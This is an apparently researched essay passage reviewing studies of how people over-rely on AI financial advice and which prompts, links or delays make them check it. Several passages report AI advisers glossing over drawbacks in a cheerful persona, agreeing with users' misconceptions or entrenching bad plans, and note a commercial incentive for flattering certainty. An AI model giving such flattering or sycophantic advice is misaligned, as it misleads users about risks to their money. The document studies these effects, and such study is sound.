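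Reading one answer won't reveal this problem, because each portfolio looks reasonable and comes with a fluent explanation that may mention the client's age and debts. A relative who read the answer would probably approve it. The checker has to know the user's circumstances and work out independently what would suit them to catch the mistake, which takes much longer than looking up a figure.

A later audit, *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), found a similar dependence in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It used 800 US households from a survey that had asked the same people about their willingness to take risk in 2007 and again in 2009. Across the whole survey, 41% changed their answer. The researchers gave seven models each household's 2007 finances twice, changing only the risk answer. For households whose answer had changed, the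 recommended proportion of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For someone with $50,000, a 30-point change moves $15,000 into or out of stocks.

Some of those people had good reason to change their minds, because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But in a separate test, answers given six months apart with no crisis in between changed by a similar amount. Sending exactly the same prompt twice moved the recommendation by at most 4.2 points on average. Repeating the question will therefore make the recommendation seem more stable than it is. A user would learn more by changing "moderate risk" to "low risk" and asking again.

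In Bakshi and colleagues' scripted test, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected the risk answer after a clarifying question. Such a question takes a few seconds and reduces the chance of a wrong answer, though it isn't a human check. Real clients may be less sure than scripted ones about which answer they meant.

### Accurate text and wrong choices

People may make poor decisions even when the AI-generated text they read is accurate. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes an FCA trial in which 9,305 UK adults had to choose a savings account for an imaginary saver. According to the study's annexes (FCA, *Money talks*, 2025), this saver already had emergency savings, could put away another £200 a month and didn't need the money for a year. They wanted the best interest rate and preferred cash to investments. The choices were an easy access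 account, a fixed-term account, a regular saver and a cash ISA. The right answer was the regular saver, which is designed for monthly deposits.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One read a page of questions and answers written by humans, another had the same page and could also open a chatbot called MoneyChatter, and the third had only the chatbot. An LLM generated the chatbot's text, but FCA staff had reviewed the output for accuracy and relevance, adjusted the prompts and selected the best responses. Participants could click on any of three prepared follow-up questions but couldn't type their own.

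| Group | Opened the chatbot | Chose the right account |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer page only | Not offered | 49% |
| Page and chatbot | 58% | About 48% |
| Chatbot only | 74% | About 37% |

Adding the chatbot to the page made no significant difference, and replacing the page with the chatbot reduced correct choices by 12 percentage points, partly because about a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened it and so saw no guidance. But even chatbot-only participants who clicked on at least one follow-up question chose correctly only 40% of the time, less often than people who had the page did on average.

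Participants understood the material much better than they applied it. On questions about the accounts, those with only the page got 85% right, and those with only the chatbot got 83%. Many participants knew what a regular saver was but did not see that it suited the person described.

FCA staff had already checked the text, so another check for errors would have found little to correct and would not have prevented the wrong choices. To prevent them, someone would have to compare the chosen account with the saver's needs. A non-expert who checks every figure in a chatbot's answer should therefore also ask whether the product fits their income, plans and need for access to the money. About half of the people who read human-written guidance still chose the wrong account.

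The two groups with a chatbot were still more likely to say they would consider using one for future financial decisions. This held after the researchers adjusted for scores on the last set of comprehension questions, on which most people did well. Enjoying a chatbot or finding it useful is evidently a poor sign that it has improved a decision.

The trial has several limits as evidence about chatbots in 2026. The other pilot in the same research note used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and MoneyChatter's text presumably came from models of about that age. The FCA had also instructed the LLM not to give financial advice. A current chatbot would let the user describe the saver in their own words and would probably name an account. That would help if the choice was right and do more harm if it was wrong. The guidance differed between the groups in both format and wording, so the trial can't show which of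 them caused the poorer choices. No group was assigned to go without guidance, so the trial compares a chatbot with a good web page, which many people have but may not use.

A chatbot can weaken people's mistaken beliefs about money when it is instructed to correct them. In the second of three experiments in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026), a chatbot with such instructions reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by about 49 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with an unrelated task. A chatbot told only to discuss the belief produced no average improvement. In that group, 27.6% of people came to hold their belief noticeably more strongly, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task. GPT-4o also sometimes agreed with common misconceptions when the researchers asked about them. A person who asks a chatbot to talk through a bad plan may therefore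 become more committed to it, and can't count on the benefits of a chatbot built to correct mistakes.

### Human advisers as the check

Human advisers who check an AI's advice can make mistakes too. In their review of earlier research, Choukhmane and colleagues cite evidence that human advice can be of low quality and that conflicts of interest and misconduct affect it. One study they cite, by Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, is about advisers' own misguided beliefs. Disclosing how an adviser is paid warns the client that the adviser may recommend a product because it pays more. It doesn't warn the client about an adviser who sincerely believes in a bad strategy, and who will approve an AI's answer that makes the same mistake.

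Human advisers also have trouble fitting advice to the client. Bakshi and colleagues cite research showing that they often give similar portfolios to people with different profiles. Another study they cite found that an LLM's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice. A human adviser might therefore catch an AI-generated portfolio that depends too heavily on one answer, but replace it with one the firm gives almost everyone. According to the FCA, about 80% of UK advice firms use external risk questionnaires when assessing clients' ability to bear losses, so advisers may also rely on answers the client would change a few months later.

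UK firms don't review most of their advisers' work either. The FCA found that they check about 30% of initial and replacement advice files and about 20% of ongoing advice files, and that some don't review certain types of advice at all.

Clients are mostly happy with the advice they get. In the FCA's 2024 survey, 85% of people who had received advice were confident in it, and the lang cat (2025), a consultancy, found that 93% of people who had paid for advice thought it fairly or very helpful. But the savings trial is a reason not to treat satisfaction as proof of quality. Comparing advised people's wealth with everyone else's is also unreliable. Capuano, Hainsworth and colleagues point out in an FCA research note that wealthier people are more likely to get advice, and that those who seek it might have built up more wealth even without it.

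Advisers can still be useful as a check because they can ask about facts the user left out and may notice an error in a tax rule that a relative would miss. It is not known how often they catch a chatbot's mistakes, because none of these studies gave advisers AI answers to review. It would be wrong to assume they catch nearly all of them, especially in a short meeting where the adviser sees only the AI's recommendation.

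An adviser's opinion may also be less independent than it seems. In the FCA's survey, 52% of large advice firms said they would use AI in their advice processes, as did 38% of medium-sized firms and 14% of small ones. If an adviser puts the client's question to a similar model and passes on the result, the client may pay for advice that repeats the chatbot's mistake. Before booking, it is worth asking whether the adviser will work out a recommendation from the client's own figures before looking at the chatbot's answer.

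## Why people act on fluent wrong answers

A human check can catch an error only if the user decides to have the answer checked. Several experiments have tested how readily people accept AI answers that the researchers knew were wrong. The largest used puzzles and film trivia, which have clear right answers but are less informative about financial decisions.

### A reasoning test with planted errors

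*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Checking the answer takes a few seconds and no special knowledge.

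In the first experiment, 121 people answered the questions alone. Another 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on screen beside each question and could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. Both kinds of answer came with a short explanation.

Participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. The 80% overstates its influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. The share of correct answers is a better measure:

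| Experiment | No AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, without rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, wrong AI answers lowered people's accuracy by about 14 percentage points. That figure includes questions on which people never opened the chatbot. If having the chatbot available didn't affect their answers to those questions, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where they did open it. The second experiment supports this assumption, since people who used the chatbot once or never scored about the same as people who didn't have it.

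Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale. Their accuracy rose much less, to about 51% on average, because half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. The time limit hardly changed how often they followed wrong AI answers (72%, against 75% without a limit), but it made them worse at finding the right answer themselves. In a pooled analysis of all three experiments, people who had consulted a wrong AI answer rejected it and got the question right 20% of the time. Under the time limit, they did so only 6% of the time, and 14% of the time they rejected the AI's answer but were still wrong. Someone who begins to doubt a chatbot's tax answer an hour before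 the filing deadline may also fail to find the right one.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback, and followed right answers slightly more often. But they still accepted 58% of the wrong answers. Wrong answers also lowered accuracy more in this group, by 19 points compared with having no AI, versus 12 points in the other group, because people who were trying harder would have done better on their own.

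The rewards and the feedback were given together, so it isn't clear which helped. People deciding about their own money already have a reason to be right, but they seldom get quick feedback, such as being told the same day that they have picked the wrong pension option.

### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides the person's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole. A borrower is offloading if they have a chatbot add up the fees on three mortgages and then compare the deals themselves, but surrendering if they ask which mortgage to take and apply for it without considering why.

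The experiments don't directly show how much people thought about the AI's answers. Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender when someone consulted a wrong AI answer and then gave it as their own. A participant who read the explanation, tested it and found it convincing looks the same in the data as one who copied the answer straight away. Both show overreliance, which means acting on an AI output that is wrong.

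People differed a good deal in how much they relied on the chatbot. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who did well on a two-minute reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were more likely to resist them. Reasoning ability may not help much with many money questions, though, because they depend on facts that people have to look up, such as the annual ISA allowance.

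### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who realise they don't know something have a reason to look it up or ask someone. Access to AI can remove that reason, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The AI advice was almost always wrong, because the researchers had chosen details that the model was likely to make up.

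In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a later experiment, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Yet across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people got 28% of questions right without AI and 9% with it. Some people with AI must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, in favour of the AI's.

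Three of the experiments also tested small payments. A correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining to answer cost nothing, so answering made sense only for someone at least 50% sure. With these payments, people asked for AI advice less often and got more questions right, but with AI available they still declined no more than 8% of the time. Based on the averages from the first of these experiments, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question, while people without it lost about 1 cent.

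The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically. This matters for money questions because search engines now show AI summaries above their results. Someone who meant to read the tax authority's own page may see an answer first and feel no need to open it.

Film trivia is very different from pension decisions, and 10 cents gave people little reason to be careful. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the AI is usually right. They didn't record whether people who rejected the advice had looked elsewhere. Still, the result suggests a problem with telling people to check whenever they feel unsure, because seeing an answer can make them feel sure.

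### Why people check a reliable system less

Researchers studied similar behaviour long before chatbots. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people did a simulated flight task with or without a reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its recommendations when other instruments contradicted them. Both errors are examples of automation bias. A related problem, automation complacency, is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants because it is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey on how people scrutinise automated aids less as they come to trust them.

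Someone who starts out careful can still become complacent, because most checks find no mistake. Suppose one AI answer in 20 is wrong and a check catches half of all errors. The user will then find a mistake in only one check out of 40, and there is a 60% chance that 20 checks in a row will find nothing. If a check costs £20 and a wrong answer costs £2,000, each check prevents an average loss of £50 and is well worth making, even though the user will usually spend the £20 and find nothing.

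Some loss of caution is justified, because a run of clean checks is evidence that the AI is reliable. Suppose a user first thinks error rates of 1% and 10% are equally likely, for an average of 5.5%. After 20 checks that find no errors, they should lower that estimate to about 3.6%. Another check would still prevent an average loss of £36, so it would be complacent to treat the risk as zero and stop checking.

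A user who stops checking also stops learning how often the AI is wrong. Some errors would come to light anyway, for example when an insurer rejects a claim. Others may continue to look like good answers because the user never notices the cost, such as a few pounds of extra interest every month from paying off the wrong debt first.

Complacency doesn't fully explain the results of the reasoning test. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, so it couldn't have a good record during the experiment. Participants may have trusted it because they had used ChatGPT elsewhere. But in the third experiment, some participants saw feedback after every question and still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers.

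### Tone as a guide to quality

People may act on wrong AI answers partly because of how the answers are written. Blanchard and colleagues point out that correct and invented AI answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. A friend who is guessing about a pension may hesitate, be vague or change their story, which can warn the listener. A chatbot can state a made-up tax rule as confidently as a real one, so this usual way of spotting a poor source no longer works. A chatbot also tends to give a single answer, while a page of search results may show two sites that disagree.

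Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested whether people can tell good AI investment advice from bad. They used data from 60 participants recruited through a university. Each participant read a short story about an investor and played that person. An AI adviser asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four stocks, one at a time. The participant then ranked the stocks, and the researchers compared the ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores. They scored the match on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. A ranking that differs only by swapping two neighbouring stocks scores 0.8.

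Participants scored 0.11 on average when their adviser didn't use the investor's preferences and 0.31 when it did. With the second kind of adviser, the average was 0.48 when the AI had captured more than half of the preferences. When it hadn't, the average was −0.23, which means the participants tended to favour the less suitable stocks. Sometimes the AI invented a preference. In other cases the participant had confused two terms, such as "growth stock" and "value stock", and given the AI a wrong answer.

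The participants didn't notice the difference in quality. They rated the two advisers almost identically for understanding their needs and knowing the stocks. They rated the better adviser significantly higher only for providing the financial knowledge they needed.

In the second half of the study, both advisers used the investor's preferences, but one had an extroverted persona and the other a conscientious one. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks. The conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words and gave a more balanced view of each stock. Some participants described it as less confident.

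| | Extroverted adviser | Conscientious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's ranking (−1 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Willingness to use the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Overall satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 5.3 |

People were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser, although they made worse choices with it. The difference in decision quality could easily be due to chance, since this half of the study had only 31 people, and the difference in satisfaction wasn't statistically significant. The study also used Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A current model would probably misunderstand fewer investors, but it wouldn't necessarily make people better at judging advice. If users like cheerful certainty, a company that wants them to return has a reason to provide it, and may lose customers if it honestly answers "it depends".

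### The same advice in three styles

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, looked at style separately from content. They wrote three versions of advice on each of eight decisions, including credit card debt, travel insurance and graduate school, and kept the facts, figures and recommendation the same in all three. The AI version was neutral and analytical. The expert version sounded like a financial planner explaining a principle, and the peer version like someone on an online forum describing their own experience. The researchers labelled the source correctly, incorrectly or not at all, and 285 US adults each rated four pieces of advice.

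The expert style scored higher than the AI style on nine of the ten ratings, including trust and willingness to follow the advice. The differences were modest, about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale for trust and for willingness. Most of the differences remained when the advice had no label, so the wording alone was enough to produce them. People found the peer style easy to read but thought its source knew less than the source of the AI-style advice.

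Correct labels made little difference. In a more exploratory comparison, people rated AI-style advice as better, and as a better fit for the person's situation, when it was labeled as coming from a certified financial planner than when it had no label. This is a reason to be wary of apps that present AI advice under a professional's name. Even an accurate label doesn't show whether the wording reflects expertise, since anyone can ask a chatbot to write like a financial planner.

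*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a second paper on the same experiment, is more encouraging about people's sense of risk. Participants worried more about being harmed or misled when the decision had large or lasting consequences, and less when an established financial principle supported the advice, as with paying off high-interest debt. But participants who thought they understood AI well rated the advice as clearer and its source as more knowledgeable, so familiarity with AI may not make people more critical of its advice.

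None of the advice in this experiment was deliberately wrong, and nobody had to act on it. The experiment therefore shows that style affects trust in sound advice, but not how often people would follow bad advice written in the style of a financial planner. The participants also knew more about finance than many people who ask chatbots for help, averaging 2.7 out of 3 on a short financial literacy test.

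### What people say about their own checking

People describe themselves as much more careful than the experiments suggest. In the FCA's April 2026 survey, most of those who had used AI to choose a financial product said they had compared its advice with other information, and no more than a quarter said they had followed its suggestion. In the first reasoning experiment, however, people accepted 80% of the wrong answers.

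Part of the gap comes from the survey question, which asked what people did after using AI and let them choose more than one answer. Someone who compared a recommended credit card with two others and then applied for it might tick only "compared", so more people may have followed the advice than said so. The results also come from only 630 people across several products, so the figure for any one product is fairly rough.

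The situations also differ. A person buying home insurance has to visit an insurer's or a comparison site to get a quote, so they see other information whether or not they set out to check the AI. In the reasoning experiments, Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside help, so those participants could check an answer only by thinking it through, which is harder than looking it up. Real purchases also involve more money than the experiments' 20-cent bonus. So some of the reported checking is probably real.

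People may also overstate how much they compare sources, because careful shoppers are expected to do so and a quick glance at a provider's page is easy to remember as a comparison. Blanchard and colleagues suggest studying behavior that a survey can't show, such as which sources people open and whether they change their answer.

The FCA survey also shows that many people understand that a fluent answer can be wrong. While 57% trusted AI tools to explain things clearly, only 20% trusted them to admit when they don't know something and 16% to avoid giving misleading information. But roughly one in five consumers use AI at least monthly and do trust it on those last two points, and their other answers are worrying. Of this group, 39% thought there was a route to complain if AI advice went wrong, compared with 18% of more sceptical regular users. They were also more willing to give up the chance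 to check an answer before money moves, with 51% saying they were likely to use an AI that manages their finances on its own, against 21% of the sceptics.

Among financially vulnerable people, 28% said they would use an AI tool that acts alone within set rules, compared with 20% of everyone surveyed. They may have the most to gain from a tool that prevents missed payments, but they are also less able to absorb the loss if it makes a mistake.

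### When accepting an answer quickly is reasonable

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. A participant who copied the chatbot every time would have got about 50% of the questions right, slightly more than the 46% people got alone in the first experiment. Copying was therefore reasonable for an average participant who wasn't going to try harder, but a poor choice for people with rewards and feedback, who got 64% right without AI.

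Accepting an answer quickly makes more sense when little money is at stake. Suppose someone with £500 asks a chatbot which easy access account to open, and there is a 20% chance that it picks one paying 1 percentage point less than the best. The mistake would cost £5 a year, so the expected loss is £1 a year. Ten minutes of checking costs over £3 for someone who values their time at £20 an hour, so even a perfect check isn't worth making. The saver can also move the money later if a better rate turns up.

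The same habit is harder to defend for larger decisions, and the size of a decision isn't always obvious. A travel insurance policy may cost £40, but a mistake like the one Which? found about past illnesses could cost the traveller a medical claim worth thousands. The price of a product is therefore a poor guide to whether advice about it needs checking. It is better to ask what a wrong answer could cost, and probably easier to ask before reading a confident reply.

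## Which prompts and delays make people check

People often accept fluent answers without checking them, so researchers have tried adding warnings, links, coloured highlights and waiting times. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports the trials closest to a spending decision, which are about car shopping.

### Shopping for a car with AI

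In the first experiment, 90 people in the US played the owner of a delivery business and made five choices, each between two SUVs. For each choice, they had to find which SUV had more cargo space, with the seats folded down, relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that wrote an answer without links. The researchers knew that the tool tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, so they put that car in everyone's fifth choice.

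| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the search experience (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

AI search halved the time without reducing accuracy on the routine choices, where the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance. On the fifth choice, it halved accuracy, but the people using it still rated their results as no less reliable than the other group rated theirs.

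Of the 51 people using AI search, 27 got a wrong answer from the tool on the fifth choice. Without being prompted to check, none of them caught the error, and all 27 picked the wrong car. The other 24 got right answers and picked the right car. Eleven of those 24 had made at least four searches, but the tool gave them no wrong answers, so they had no error to catch. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), the wrong figure was abnormally small for a large SUV, yet nobody who saw it searched again.

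Ordinary search took 1.8 minutes longer, which costs 60p for someone who values their time at £20 an hour. If one question in 100 resembled the fifth choice, the extra time would be worth it whenever a wrong choice cost more than about £130.

In the second experiment, 120 people made three choices, all with AI search. The tool used the older GPT-3, which let the researchers see the probability the model assigned to each figure it wrote. Some participants saw figures with a probability of 50% or less marked in red, others also saw the more probable figures marked in green, and the rest saw no highlighting. On the third choice, where the first answer was often wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

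Highlighting worked mainly by getting people to search again. Among those who began by asking for the full comparison, 15 of 31 people with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question on the third choice, compared with 5 of 24 on the second choice, where the answers were mostly right. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 did so on either choice. People rated the tool slightly lower with highlighting, but the difference was not significant.

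The experiment's conditions favoured highlighting more than real use would. The researchers picked an error in which the model had low confidence, whereas a high-confidence error would have appeared in green or without any mark. They also gave the model the correct measurements after the first search on the third choice, so anyone who searched again was likely to get the right answer. A real chatbot might repeat its mistake. Even so, more than four in ten people with highlighting chose the wrong car.

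### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

A general warning is much easier to add than highlighting, but there is little evidence that it changes what people do. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. For each case, students chose a diagnosis, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it.

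The title claims more than the trial can support. The results are compatible with the warning either halving or doubling the odds that a student changed their mind. The students also took so little of the AI's advice that there was little overreliance for a warning to reduce. A warning might help people more if they accept most wrong answers, as the participants in Shaw and Nave's reasoning test did.

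*The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that disclaimers can create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions. But it relied on 52 people, mostly young and highly educated, to rate their own trust. It didn't measure whether they had read the disclaimer or checked anything.

General warnings that AI makes mistakes repeat what most people already know. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. Respondents disliked general warnings and reacted better to advice to check the results, although people don't necessarily act on messages they like.

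A general warning also applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help the user decide which ones to check. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which discrediting AI made people more skeptical of it generally but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. They thought it more promising to tell people where a system tends to fail, which improved error detection across three kinds of task in another study. For example, a chatbot could warn that savings rates and tax thresholds may be out of date, since Which? found errors in both. None of the studies in their review tested a notice like this on money questions.

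### Why links can help where explanations harm

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and explanations separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, half included a paragraph of explanation, and half included three links to real, relevant web pages. The table shows how often people gave Theta's answer as their own.

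| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as a useful check should. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the last row is probably the most realistic. It shows that people accepted wrong answers about as often when they came with both an explanation and links as when they came with neither.

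Blanchard and colleagues suggest that links make checking easier, while explanations can make an answer feel complete. When Theta's answer was wrong and had no links, an explanation reduced the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. With explanations, people rated the justification for right and wrong answers equally, at 5.5 out of 7. With links alone, they rated it 4.5 for right answers and 3.9 for wrong ones.

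Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. They were also more likely to be right when Theta was right. Opening links was associated with about one extra minute per question, which costs 34p at £20 an hour. If one answer in ten is wrong and the links caused the full 13-point gain, that minute is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about £27. The real gain may be smaller, because people who open links may be more careful anyway.

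When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still got 63% of the questions wrong. These links were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and made statements that their sources didn't support. A user checking a chatbot's claim about pension tax should look for the claim on the linked page and check that the page covers the right country and tax year.

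Some explanations did help by contradicting themselves. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil put more than two-thirds of South Americans there, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions like this. People agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Most people still missed or ignored contradictions they could have found without any other source.

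Other experiments suggest that explanations can do harm. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over having none. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem independently. A step-by-step explanation of a loan calculation may meet this condition, but a confident description of a pension rule doesn't, because the reader still has to look the rule up.

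### Disclaimers, highlighting and implied answers

A prompt that makes people reject bad advice may also make them reject good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects with 400 US participants. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of items in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice came in one of four versions:

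- plain advice with an explanation
- the same advice with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the user's own problem
- the same advice with the words the model was less sure of highlighted
- an argument for the answer, or most of the calculation, without the answer itself.

The results for the logic questions cover only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Version | Good advice followed | Bad advice resisted |
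|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Answer implied | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice. It worked better than the warning in the medical trial, perhaps because it included instructions and a statement that the AI might not know people's circumstances. In the jar task, none of the three changes significantly improved the balance. Each person saw the reminder only a few times, and Bo and colleagues point out that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

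Highlighting and implied answers made people more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad. Compared with plain advice, highlighting led people to resist bad advice more often, by 18 percentage points, but to follow good advice less often, by 14 points, though the second change could be due to chance. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, highlighting would help overall only if more than about 44% of the disputed advice was wrong. If only 10% was wrong, people would reject about two more pieces of bad advice and 13 more pieces of good advice per 100 disagreements. This extra rejection of good advice corresponds to a high f in the break-even rule, where f is the chance that a check overturns a correct answer.

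All three changes also made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting made them think it less accurate. When the AI left the last step of the jar calculation to the participant, people spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first attempt, and the share who moved towards good advice at all fell from 91% to 67%. An app that made users do a sum to find its recommended pension contribution might lose many of those who would have benefited from the recommendation.

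Highlighting worked much better in the car experiment, where people could ask again and usually get the right measurement. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to use other resources, so a reminder to verify could only make them reconsider the advice. Their trial therefore shows how people respond to doubt when they have no new information to check the advice against.

### Deciding first or waiting

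Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, hold back the AI's answer to encourage people to think for themselves first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an influential early trial, analysed results from 199 people who looked at photos of meals and chose an ingredient to replace, aiming to cut carbohydrates without changing the flavour much. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to either decide first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds.

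| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Holding back the AI's suggestion reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But people still did much worse on those questions than they would have without AI, and accuracy across all questions barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that holding back its suggestions lowered accuracy on the rest by about five percentage points. It made no significant difference whether people had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it or wait for it.

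Overreliance fell significantly only among people who said they enjoyed hard thinking. They also trusted and liked the designs with forced steps less than the design that showed the suggestion immediately. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forced steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision a lot. In personal finance, this could mean asking for the user's own view before a pension withdrawal but not before a comparison of easy access accounts.

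Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person trial in which three kinds of forced step failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In Bo and colleagues' trial, everyone answered alone before seeing the advice, but with the plain version they still followed 56% of the bad advice on the logic questions.

### What the trials recorded

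Few of these experiments show whether people verified anything. In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues classify Kim and colleagues' experiment as examining verification, but not the car and meal experiments or the trials by Bo and Kıyak. They add that researchers often tried to change skepticism or verification without measuring either, and inferred any change from people's final answers.

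One study in the review logged the behaviour of 77 people using an AI with planted errors to take quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. Those who relied most on the AI often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the step of understanding the task. They also accepted false information even after hesitating over it. This suggests that a prompt that only creates doubt may come too late or do too little.

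None of the review's 18 studies involved a decision about the participants' own savings, debts or taxes, and nobody in the car experiments bought a car. The review also found no study that compared topics, so it isn't known whether people check an answer about tax more carefully than one about trivia. People may be more careful with their own money, but they may also know less about pensions than about the meals in the photos.

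### When extra time helps

A delay alone can make an AI's answer look better than it is. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan and Yin (2026) made people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before an AI began to answer. The length of the delay didn't change how people used the AI. But those who waited 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer, because many took a longer wait as a sign that the AI was thinking. A financial app that paused before giving a recommendation might therefore make users trust the recommendation more without making them check it.

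Time helps more when people have something to examine. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time were better at judging whether sources were relevant and trustworthy and which side they supported. But within this group, those who could use an AI throughout scored 34% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44% for those without AI. The effect was modest and the researchers urge caution, but it suggests that people may spend extra time consulting the AI and pay less attention to the sources.

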